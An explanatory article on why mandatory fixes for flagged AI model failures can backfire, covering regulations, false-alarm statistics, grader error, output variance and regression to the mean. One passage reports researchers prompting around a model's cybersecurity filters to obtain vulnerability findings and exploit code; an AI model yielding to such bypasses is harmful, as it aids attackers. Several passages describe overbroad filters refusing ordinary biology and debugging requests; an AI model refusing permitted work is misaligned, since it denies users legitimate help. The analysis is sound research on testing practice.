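# When mandatory fixes for flagged model failures make behavior worse

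## Which rules require model failures to be fixed, and how can a fix do harm?

Companies that build AI models test them before release and monitor them afterwards. A flag is a test result, outside report or automatic alert indicating that a model has failed. Remediation is any change a developer makes to the system because of a flag, such as more training, a new instruction, a filter or a return to an older version. Laws, company policies and automated repair tools often push developers to remediate flagged failures, usually with good reason, since some failures are dangerous. But every fix changes a complicated system, and some fixes make it worse.

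On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, a US AI company, released its model Claude Fable 5 with filters against dangerous cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt around the filters and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and put export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and access returned on July 1. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and users whose requests are flagged get an answer from a less capable model.

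The fix seems to have brought little benefit. Anthropic ran the same exploit task on eight other models, several of them much weaker, and all eight produced the same demonstration. This is the company's own assessment, and it had a commercial interest in playing the finding down, but the comparison is easy to check. Anthropic doesn't describe the government's order as requiring this particular fix, though the government hardly needed to require it while the product was off the market.

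### How developers test models

Tests are made up of items, each with a prompt and a rule for what counts as an acceptable answer. An item can be a question with a known answer, a longer task for the model to carry out, or a red-teaming prompt, which people use to try to provoke a failure. The tester sends the prompt to the model and records the output. A grader, which can be a person, a program or an AI model, then decides whether the output counts as a failure.

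Graders make mistakes, and there is usually too much output for people to read all of it. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), a study of repairs to models that answer harmful requests, sent 15,314 prompts to each of eight models and got 122,512 answers. It sorted them with WildGuard, an AI model that labels answers as refusals or not and as safe or unsafe. To check the labels, three people read 202 prompts and answers from the study. WildGuard agreed with their majority verdict on refusals 92.6% of the time. It missed 11 refusals and labeled 4 other answers as refusals when the majority did not. The three readers did not always agree with each other either.

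A second source of trouble, unrelated to the grader, is that a model's answers vary between runs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different early draw can change the whole answer, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a dangerous answer on another, even though the model hasn't changed. If the model answers badly on one run in five, a single test run will miss the problem 80% of the time.

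Canesse and colleagues removed this noise by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable token, so they could attribute a failure to the model and the prompt rather than to chance. This makes the test less realistic if the finished product samples tokens at random, because its users will see answers that the test never produced.

### The main kinds of fix

Once a developer decides to act on a flag, the available fixes differ a good deal in what they touch.

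| Fix | What the developer changes | Where effects can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Any answer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message | Every conversation that carries the instructions |
| Filter | A separate classifier that checks requests or answers and blocks some | Any request that resembles the blocked kind |
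| Activation steering | The model's internal signals while it computes an answer | Every answer, or only those that meet a set condition |
| Rollback | The version in service, which goes back to an earlier one | Everything that differs between the two versions |

Steering is the least familiar of these. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, describe it as adding a learned direction to the model's hidden activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The weights don't change, so the developer can switch steering on and off without retraining the model.

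Filters are what most users notice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds one. Staff write rules separating allowed from blocked content, use the rules to produce training examples, train a small classifier on the examples, and test it. The classifier can err by blocking a harmless request (a false positive) or letting a harmful one through (a false negative), and moving the boundary to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other. Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary so that the filter also catches some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

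### What the rules require

The most direct duty is in Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. These include AI used in certain regulated products (Annex I) and AI for listed sensitive uses such as biometric identification (Annex III). According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that considers, or has "reason to consider", that such a system does not conform to the Act must "immediately take the necessary corrective actions" to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

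This duty sets a low bar for evidence and a very short deadline. A provider must act once it has reason to believe that its system breaches the Act, even if it isn't certain. A single wrong answer in a test will rarely be reason enough, because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, not a perfect one. The words "necessary" and "as appropriate" also leave room for judgment.

Article 20 does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved its start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Most systems already on the market by then will come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider might therefore put off a large repair to an older system to avoid bringing it under the Act.

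A narrower duty in the same European Union regulation took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A system not intended for this is still banned if such output is reasonably foreseeable and "reproducible" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. A single output that nobody can obtain again does not meet the reproducibility condition. The regulation's preamble lists refusal training, prompt design, filters and usage restrictions among the possible measures, and leaves the choice largely to the provider.

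General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, fall under a different part of the Act. It requires providers of the most advanced ones to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. According to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, the duty to mitigate is binding, and the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to meet it. Companies that follow the Code are presumed to comply.

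Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations, and assess the risks again. The company defines "acceptable" in advance, using measurable tiers with a safety margin. These tiers could also serve as remediation thresholds (the strength of evidence and severity of harm at which a flag must lead to a fix). The company must therefore act when it judges the overall risk unacceptable, a judgment that draws on many test results. The repeat assessment covers the same systemic risks as the first. Measure 4.2 does not require anyone to count the harmless requests that a mitigation now blocks, although the Code's recitals encourage targeted methods that spare useful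 abilities and note that this precision takes more technical effort.

Company policies can be more specific. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 without further scoring. One worked example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it now scores 0 because every scanner finds it.

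Anthropic promises to begin mitigation immediately only for the most severe class of findings, and only after it has confirmed the severity. The severity scale is an early draft, not a binding policy. Reviewers may raise a finding above its calculated level but may never lower it. The June finding would still probably rank at or near the bottom, because weaker models could do the same thing.

Medical device makers have had a duty of this kind for decades. Since February 2, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration's quality rule for devices has incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485 (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, 2026). Under the wording printed in *A Guide to Medical Device Corrective Action and Preventative Action (CAPA)* (In Compliance Magazine), a manufacturer must eliminate the causes of "nonconformities" (failures to meet a requirement) without undue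 delay, but its actions must be "proportionate to the effects". It must also verify that the corrective action does not damage the safety or performance of the device, and later review whether the action worked. The older US rule already had a similar check for harm, but Article 20 of the AI Act has none.

The Global Harmonization Task Force's *Quality management system* (2010), non-binding guidance from regulators and industry, goes further in separating a reported failure from the decision to fix it. It distinguishes a correction, which removes the detected fault, from a corrective action, which removes its cause. For an AI model, training it to refuse the one prompt it failed on is a correction, while finding and removing the cause of the failure is a corrective action. The guidance tells manufacturers to set their thresholds for escalation in advance, with reports alleging death or serious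 injury going straight to the improvement stage. It also gives an example in which no correction is needed. An employee has left a supplier's number out of a research report, but the report includes the supplier's name and the procedure is sound and well known to staff, so the firm just continues monitoring.

### Where the habit of fixing everything comes from

None of these rules requires a fix for every failed test. That stricter requirement comes from everyday practices, such as launch checklists that block a release until every item passes, bug trackers that close a ticket only after someone changes something, and repair tools that edit whatever they flag.

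Overuse of corrective action is better documented in medical devices. An In Compliance Magazine article, based on one professional's work with dozens of firms, describes some that open a formal corrective action for nearly every complaint or nonconformity. Dozens pile up, and staff either leave them open for months or rush them through without dealing with the underlying problem. This is one person's experience, not a survey, and the same article describes other firms that open far too few. In 2016, procedures for corrective and preventive action were the most common subject of citations in FDA warning letters about device quality systems, with 57 of 594. A firm that fears such a letter has reason to open a corrective action when in doubt.

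Records of this kind are scarcer for AI developers, but the June case is one. Although Anthropic judged the flagged behavior to be borderline and the work to be routine defensive security, it shipped a fix in under three weeks. The way researchers score automated repair has a related weakness. Canesse and colleagues point out that standard evaluations mainly test whether an attacker can still break the model. A patch that blocks the exact prompts in the evaluation will still score well even if it fails on close variants of them or refuses harmless prompts with the same wording.

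### Three routes to harm

The flag may be a false alarm, perhaps because the grader misread the answer or the test item was badly written. A fix then has no fault to correct, and any effect it has on the model is harm. For instance, a team using WildGuard to look for needless refusals would risk loosening the model's safeguards to fix responses that a human reader would not consider refusals.

Even when a flag is correct, a fix can appear to work by chance. Suppose a model answers a prompt badly on one run in five. A tester catches a bad run, and an engineer adds a line to the system prompt that doesn't fix the fault. The tester runs the item again and it passes, as it would have four times in five without the new line. The team closes the ticket, so nobody is looking for the fault anymore. The useless line also stays in the system prompt, where it may affect other answers.

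A fix can also work but change behavior well beyond the fault. This happened in June. The bypass was real, and the filter stops it in over 99% of cases, but the filter also catches ordinary debugging. The usual symptom is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Steering also has side effects, and Ong and colleagues found them to be common in a study of 67 behaviors in three models.

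Fable 5's original biology filter shows how much a filter can overreach. The model launched with almost all biology questions blocked, as a precaution rather than in response to a flag. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter to allow everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork while still blocking research that could serve a weapons program. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, so most of what the old one caught was material the company was willing to allow. By September Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but the list did not include cybersecurity, the subject of the June fix.

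## How many flagged failures are false alarms?

Language models fail at almost anything once in a while, so one bad answer doesn't show that a model has a fault worth fixing. A more useful definition of a fault is a failure rate above some limit. Suppose a company tolerates a 2% failure rate on a certain kind of prompt, runs 100 such prompts, and flags the behavior if five or more answers fail. A model whose true failure rate is 2% will still be flagged in about 5% of such tests, through bad luck in the prompts and the sampled tokens. That 5% is the test's false-alarm rate, or α (alpha). If the true failure rate is 7%, the test flags it about 84% of the time, which is the test's power against a fault of that size.

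Raising the cutoff from five failures to six lowers the false-alarm rate to about 1.5%, but it also lowers the power to about 71%. The company has to run more prompts to improve both.

### The chance of at least one false alarm

Suppose the company tests m behaviors, once each, and all of them are within their limits. Each test passes with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, they all pass with probability (1 − α)^m, so the chance of at least one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, is 1 − (1 − α)^m.

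With α at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% for 5 tests, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. A launch checklist that requires a model to pass all 100 such tests would block a faultless model more than 99% of the time.

Tests of the same model are rarely independent, because they share prompt templates, source texts and graders. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) shows that if each of m tests has a false-alarm probability of α, the chance of at least one false alarm is between α and m times α, however the tests depend on each other. It is lowest when the false alarms all occur together and highest when no two do.

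The average number of false alarms is m times α whether or not the tests are correlated, but correlation affects how they cluster. With α at 5%, twenty perfectly correlated tests raise no false alarms 95% of the time and twenty at once the other 5%. A developer who sees all twenty fail together might take this as overwhelming evidence, but it is no stronger than the evidence from one failed test.

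*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how large this effect can be in AI testing. DROP, a reading benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions about it. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) was three times as large as the usual formula gives. The 9,622 questions therefore measure a model's overall score about as precisely as 1,000 unrelated questions would.

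### What share of the flags is false

Suppose a developer tests 400 behaviors, 20 of which are faulty, with 80% power and α at 5%. The tests flag 16 of the 20 faulty behaviors and 5% of the 380 sound ones, which is 19. So 19 of the 35 flags, or 54%, are false alarms. If a policy requires a fix for every flag, more than half of the fixes will be for behaviors that had no fault.

The 5% error rate is a share of the sound behaviors, and the 54% is a share of the flags. The second number depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of behaviors that are truly faulty. With the same tests and 400 behaviors:

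| Truly faulty behaviors | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 10 | 6% |
| 80 | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 20 | 16 | 19 | 54% |
| 4 | about 3 | about 20 | 86% |

So a rule to fix every flagged failure works best on a model with many real faults. As the developer repairs those faults, the base rate falls, and false alarms make up a growing share of the flags from the same tests. Red-teamers look for weak points, so their flags probably start from a higher base rate and include a smaller share of false alarms than flags from a routine sweep of 400 behaviors.

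Low power also raises the share of flags that are false. If the tests caught only 40% of real faults, there would be 8 true flags and the same 19 false ones, so 70% of the flags would be false.

### Correcting for many tests

The standard corrections work on p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the behavior is in fact within its limit. In the 100-prompt test, eight failures give a p-value of about 0.001. Suppose a developer tests eight behaviors and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest:

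| Behavior | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| B | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| C | 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| D | 0.026 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
| E | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| F | 0.045 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| G | 0.200 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
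| H | 0.600 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |

Without any correction, the developer flags everything at or below 0.05, which is A to F.

The Bonferroni procedure divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result, 0.00625, as the cutoff for all of them. Only A qualifies. The procedure keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, then 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cutoff. A and B are below their cutoffs, but C is above its cutoff of 0.00833, so the developer flags only A and B.

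The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false alarms. The cutoff for the smallest p-value is 1/8 of 0.05, for the next 2/8 of 0.05, and so on. The developer finds the last p-value on the list that is within its own cutoff and flags everything down to that point. Here that is E, so the developer flags A to E, including D, even though D's p-value is above its own cutoff. On average over many lists, at most 5% of the flags will be false alarms. This guarantee is weaker than Bonferroni's, and the proof that Shalizi cites requires the p-values of the sound behaviors to be independent.

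All three procedures pay for fewer false alarms with missed faults. In the example with 400 behaviors, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.05/400, or 0.000125. If the test results vary in a bell curve, all real faults are equally large and only bad results count, a test that had 80% power at the 5% level has just 12% at this one. The approximate outcomes, on average, are:

| Rule | Real faults flagged (of 20) | False alarms |
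|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% level | 16 | 19 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 2 to 3 | almost none |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% | 4 to 5 | fewer than 1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 20% | 10 | 2 |
| No correction, then a fresh test of all 35 flags | 13 | 1 |

Bonferroni would be a poor safety policy because it leaves 17 or 18 of the 20 faults in the model. Retesting, shown in the last row, does better than any of the corrections but requires 35 extra tests. It works only if the second test uses different prompts and fresh answers, and if the two tests don't share a flaw in the grader.

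Hospital regulators faced the problem of false alarms long before AI developers did. If a regulator compares 150 hospitals with the national average and flags any whose death rate differs at the 5% level, it will flag seven or eight on average even if all 150 are equally good. A Bonferroni correction would prevent most of these false alarms but miss many dangerous hospitals. *Use of the False Discovery Rate When Comparing Multiple Health Care Providers* (Jones, Ohlssen and Spiegelhalter, 2008) proposes controlling the share of flagged hospitals that are actually ordinary. A regulator can then choose that share based on what a flag leads to, accepting more false alarms for a phone call than for a public warning.

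However, the correction is reliable only if the p-values are accurate. Hospitals differ in ways that adjustments for age and illness miss. If the calculation ignores this extra variation, the p-values will be too small, and any of the three procedures will flag too many hospitals.

### Checking the same thing again

A company can have the same problem with a single metric if it checks often enough. If it tests one sound behavior every week, on new data, with α at 5%, it can expect two or three false alarms a year and has a 93% chance of at least one.

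If the company instead adds each week's data to a growing total and tests the total, successive tests share data, so the chance of a false alarm builds up more slowly. For a normally distributed measure tested at the two-sided 5% level after equal amounts of new data, that chance is about 14% after 5 checks, 19% after 10 and 25% after 20, and it keeps rising toward certainty as the checks continue. The company can keep it within 5% across the whole series by using a stricter cutoff at each check, as drug and vaccine safety monitors do.

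In *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, Micco (2016) described software tests that both pass and fail on identical code. About 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave such a "flaky" result, and almost 16% of the tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the switches from passing to failing after a code change involved a flaky test.

A typical Google project had about 1,000 tests and needed all of them to pass before release. At a false alarm rate of 1.5%, around 15 would fail falsely each time. Engineers had to investigate each one, and Micco reports that they commonly ignored real failures in flaky tests because so many earlier failures had been false. A requirement to act on every failure can therefore weaken the response to real ones.

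One of Google's remedies was to report a flaky test as failed only after three failures in a row. This cuts false alarms sharply, but a 15-minute test then takes 45 minutes to reveal a real break. The rule would also work poorly for language models. When ordinary code fails a test at random, the fault is often in the test. But a model that gives a dangerous answer on one run in five has a real fault, and it would fail three times in a row less than 1% of the time.

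### How much AI test results vary

A developer can in theory choose α, but many run each item once and act on the result without knowing how much it would change on a second run.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs of AI agents that fix software bugs. They ran the 500 tasks of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark ten times under each of 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks its tokens). The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A three-point drop after an update could therefore easily be noise.

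The variation is much larger for single tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run. In five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times, so its result varied between runs on 37% of the tasks. An engineer comparing two single runs of this agent would find a long list of "new failures" even if nothing had changed.

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) did not remove the noise. Tiny rounding differences arise when servers process requests in parallel or in different batches. These differences can change an early token, and every later step builds on that token. So Canesse and colleagues may not have removed all the noise from their study of repairs. Miller had already advised against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the behavior being tested.

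Whether a model refuses a harmful request can also vary from run to run. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures. An AI judge classified each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one verdict. For one model, the verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time.

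The unstable prompts were mostly borderline cases. Of the 112 that asked for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable by Larsen's measure, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. This suggests that chance matters least where the model's training was clearest, but the models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Some of the instability also came from the judge. When another judge graded the same answers from one model, the share of prompts with mixed verdicts fell from 32% to 27%.

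Repeated runs help separate a lasting fault from bad luck. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. A different model scored 0.10 in all three runs, which suggests a lasting fault. If each model had been run only once and scored 0.10, the two failures would have looked the same.

How much repetition helps depends on where the noise comes from. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise caused by variation in a model's answers to the same question from the noise caused by the choice of test questions. The first was usually larger across many benchmarks and pairs of models, and testers can reduce it by averaging several answers per question.

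On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if the tester compares only their overall scores. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, because the difficulty of each problem then affects both models alike. Also averaging repeated answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. The same arithmetic applies to one model before and after an update, so a five-point drop could be statistically significant with the third method but not with the first two.

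### When a model must be right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested the consistency of 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and each model got repeated tries.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when they had to get every try and every variant in a family right. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

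Random errors explain part of the drop. A model that errs at random on 3% of its answers will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The errors are still real, and they matter to anyone who wants to automate a task without checking each result. But the study also shows that the number of flags depends heavily on the standard. If one failure in any try or variant counts as a flag, the best models are flagged on about one family in seven, even though they are no worse than their 97% accuracy suggests.

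Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. This filter suits a test of weak spots, but the resulting failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. Items picked because of a failure also tend to look better when measured again, an effect known as regression to the mean.

### When the grader is wrong

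False alarms can come from grader errors as well as from chance. Suppose a company grades 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are truly bad. Its grader catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, so it flags 9 of the 10 bad outputs and about 100 of the 9,990 good ones. About 92% of its flags are false, even though it grades 99% of outputs correctly.

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), a study at Microsoft, found that 77% of an AI grader's flags were false alarms. People labeled 1,250 prompts and the models' answers to them for four kinds of harm, which gave 5,000 yes-or-no decisions about answers. In 146 of these decisions (2.9%), they judged the answer harmful. The grader, GPT-5 working from written rules, flagged 70 of those 146 cases and missed 76. It also flagged 233 cases that people had judged safe. Its overall accuracy was 93%, but a grader that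 never flagged anything would have scored 97%.

The same grader did far better on the prompts, where only about 18% of its flags were false. Its error rate on safe text was similar, roughly 4% for prompts and 5% for answers. The main difference was that harm was more common in the prompts, where it was truly present in 17% of the decisions. The grader also missed more of the harmful answers. Harm is probably rarer in ordinary use than in this collection, because the annotators wrote the prompts to cover every level of severity. The share of false flags would then be higher.

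In 143 of the 233 false alarms, the answer was safe but contained words associated with harm. Some of these answers were refusals, and others offered crisis support. Training the model to avoid such flags could teach it to stop refusing or to stop pointing people to help.

Published error rates can hide this problem when researchers check a sample with many bad outputs. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for audio models, people checked an AI judge's verdicts on 500 answers, of which 186 were unsafe. The judge missed only 3 of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so 19% of its flags were false. If 1% of answers were unsafe and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 93% of its flags would be false.

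In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of safe answers, almost the same share as in *SARSteer*. The paper reports a false positive rate of 3.7% because it divides the 10 wrongly flagged answers by all 270 answers that the experts checked. Its other figures imply that only about 75 of those were safe.

A flag that contradicts the reference label is sometimes correct. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges on answers based on supplied documents. The researchers tried to induce particular false claims in the answers and recorded which answers adopted them. The judges also flagged some answers that had avoided the false claim. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, in 2 the researchers' label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. With only 25 cases, the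 true share of false alarms among such flags could still be as high as about 12%. Even so, a developer who dismisses flags because they don't match the expected fault may be discarding correct ones.

### Why a correction for many tests doesn't cure grader error

The Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg procedures limit false alarms caused by chance, but they rely on the labels being correct. They don't correct for systematic grading errors, such as a grader repeatedly flagging harmless medical advice of a similar kind.

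Suppose a model never produces a certain kind of harmful answer, and the company's limit for such answers is 0.1%. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of answers, it will report about 100 failures in 10,000, where the limit allows about 10. That is 28 standard deviations above the limit, and the p-value is far too small for any correction to change the result. Testing more answers only makes the false finding look more certain. Retesting the flagged answers with the same grader won't help much, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes.

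A different grader might help, but the choice of grader also affects the results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) breaks down the variation in ratings on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variation, and all the judge-related components together accounted for 73%. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the same judge and reworded its instructions in ways meant to preserve their content. The rewording changed verdicts and sometimes reversed the ranking of the models. Combining the verdicts from several wordings made the results much steadier.

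Inconsistent answers from the tested model can be a bigger problem than inconsistent judges. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a fixed panel of three leading models as graders and reported that the tested models' answers varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as the grading. The panel probably explains part of the contrast with AILuminate. Questions about documents may also leave less room for disagreement than questions about what counts as unsafe. A developer has to measure both kinds of variation before deciding whether to collect more answers or improve the graders.

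For an overall failure rate, there is a way to correct for a known grader error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both describe a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. People label a sample of outputs, and the developer uses it to estimate the grader's sensitivity (the share of bad outputs it flags) and specificity (the share of good outputs it passes). Then:

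true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example with 10,000 outputs, the flagged rate is 1.089%, the specificity is 99% and the sensitivity is 90%. The formula gives 0.00089/0.89, or 0.1%, which matches the true rate of 10 in 10,000.

When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity changes the estimated failure rate a lot. If the developer's sample put the specificity at 99.2% instead of 99%, the estimated rate would be more than three times too high. At 98.8%, the estimate would be below zero. To tell these values apart, people would have to label many thousands of good outputs. Even a correct rate doesn't identify which 9 of the 109 flagged outputs are bad, so someone still has to read all 109.

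## Why do flagged failures often improve without a fix?

When a behavior scores badly on a test, the score is often partly due to chance, which probably won't lower the next score as much. Flagged behaviors therefore tend to score better the second time even if nobody has changed anything. This regression to the mean makes any fix applied between the two tests look more effective than it is.

### How far a second result moves toward the average

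Suppose a developer tests many behaviors twice. Each behavior has a true failure rate T, which stays the same, and each test adds a chance error:

first result = T + e₁

second result = T + e₂

The errors average zero, are equally large on both tests, and have no connection with each other or with T. The two results then have only T in common, so their covariance (a measure of how much they vary together) equals the variance of T. Dividing it by the variance of a single result gives the test–retest correlation:

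ρ = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of the errors)

ρ is 1 if the tests have no chance error, and 0 if all the behaviors are equally good and their results differ only by chance.

The straight line that best predicts the second result from the first has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of the first result, which is ρ again. The line also passes through the average result μ. So a behavior with a first result of x has an expected second result of

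μ + ρ(x − μ)

Say the average failure rate is 10% and ρ is 0.4. A behavior that failed on 30% of prompts the first time should fail on about 18% the second time, even if the behavior itself hasn't changed, because 30% was an overestimate. A behavior that never failed the first time should fail on about 6% of prompts the second time, also without any change.

### A patch that does nothing

Suppose a model mostly handles a set of test prompts well. The prompts' true failure rates follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which has a mean of 10%. About 37% of the prompts fail less than 5% of the time, and about 4% fail more than 30% of the time. The developer runs each prompt once and flags the ones that fail.

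Each failure adds one to the first parameter of a Beta distribution, and each pass adds one to the second. The mean, which is the expected failure rate, is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two. One failure changes Beta(1, 9) to Beta(2, 9), which has a mean of 2/11, or 18%. A flagged prompt therefore has an 82% chance of passing on its next run.

With 1,000 prompts and no change to the model, the average results are:

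| First run | Prompts | Fail the second run | Pass the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 100 | 18 | 82 |
| Passed | 900 | 82 | 818 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

If an engineer adds a useless line to the system prompt and reruns only the 100 flagged prompts, the number of failures falls from 100 to 18. Rerunning all 1,000 prompts would also reveal 82 new failures among the other 900, so the total would still be 100.

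More runs per prompt make the first measurement more reliable, but the correction is still large after five:

| Failures in the first test | Observed failure rate | Expected failure rate on later runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 18% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 27% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 35% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 55% |

A developer who treats the 60% from five runs as the true failure rate will think a useless patch has cut it by more than half.

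The 82% figure depends on failures being rare and scattered over many prompts. The effect is smaller where failures are common and persistent. Bjarnason and colleagues repeatedly ran a coding agent that failed about two-thirds of its tasks, many of them every time. A Beta distribution fitted to those results implies that about one failed task in seven would pass on the next run without any change.

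### How useless and harmful fixes survive

A patch can make the model worse and still look successful on the flagged prompts. In the Beta(1, 9) example, the share of flagged prompts that pass on the run after the patch would be:

| What the patch does to every prompt's failure rate | Flagged prompts that pass afterwards |
|---|---|
| Doubles it | 64% |
| Nothing | 82% |
| Halves it | 91% |
| Reduces it to zero | 100% |

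An engineer who sees 64 of 100 failures disappear will probably conclude that the patch mostly worked. The harm would show up in the 900 prompts that passed the first time, which nobody has a reason to rerun.

If the engineer writes a second useless patch for the 18 prompts that still fail, 13 or 14 of those prompts will pass. After two rounds, the team has closed about 95 of 100 tickets and recorded good success rates for two useless patches. Colleagues may reuse the patches elsewhere, and nobody will want to delete them because each one seems to prevent a known failure.

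A rule to fix every flagged failure makes the mistake harder to discover, because it leaves no flagged prompts unpatched to show how many failures go away by themselves.

### Accident black spots

Road authorities pick the junctions with the worst crash records and rebuild them. The explainer *What is regression to the mean?* describes a junction where left-turning cars had two crashes with suspected serious injuries in one year. Engineers changed the left-turn signals, and there were no such crashes the following year. If these crashes normally happen there once every few years, there would probably have been none that year even with the old signals.

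The effect is large across whole road networks. In Ontario, 791 one-kilometer stretches of highway had exactly three accidents each in one year, 2,373 in total. The next year they had 1,456, 39% fewer, even though accidents on the whole network rose by about 6%. In Sweden, unaltered junctions with two or more accidents in four years had roughly 30% to 40% fewer in the next three, after adjustment for the shorter period and for traffic.

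It is possible to predict the Ontario drop from the first year's figures alone. Accidents on a single stretch of road roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. For a stretch with a long-term average of m accidents a year, the probability P(k) of having k accidents satisfies

m × P(k) = (k + 1) × P(k + 1)

Adding this up over all stretches shows that the number of accidents to expect next year on stretches that had three this year equals the number that happened this year on stretches that had four. Ontario had 374 stretches with four accidents each, for a total of 1,496. The stretches with three accidents had 1,456 the next year.

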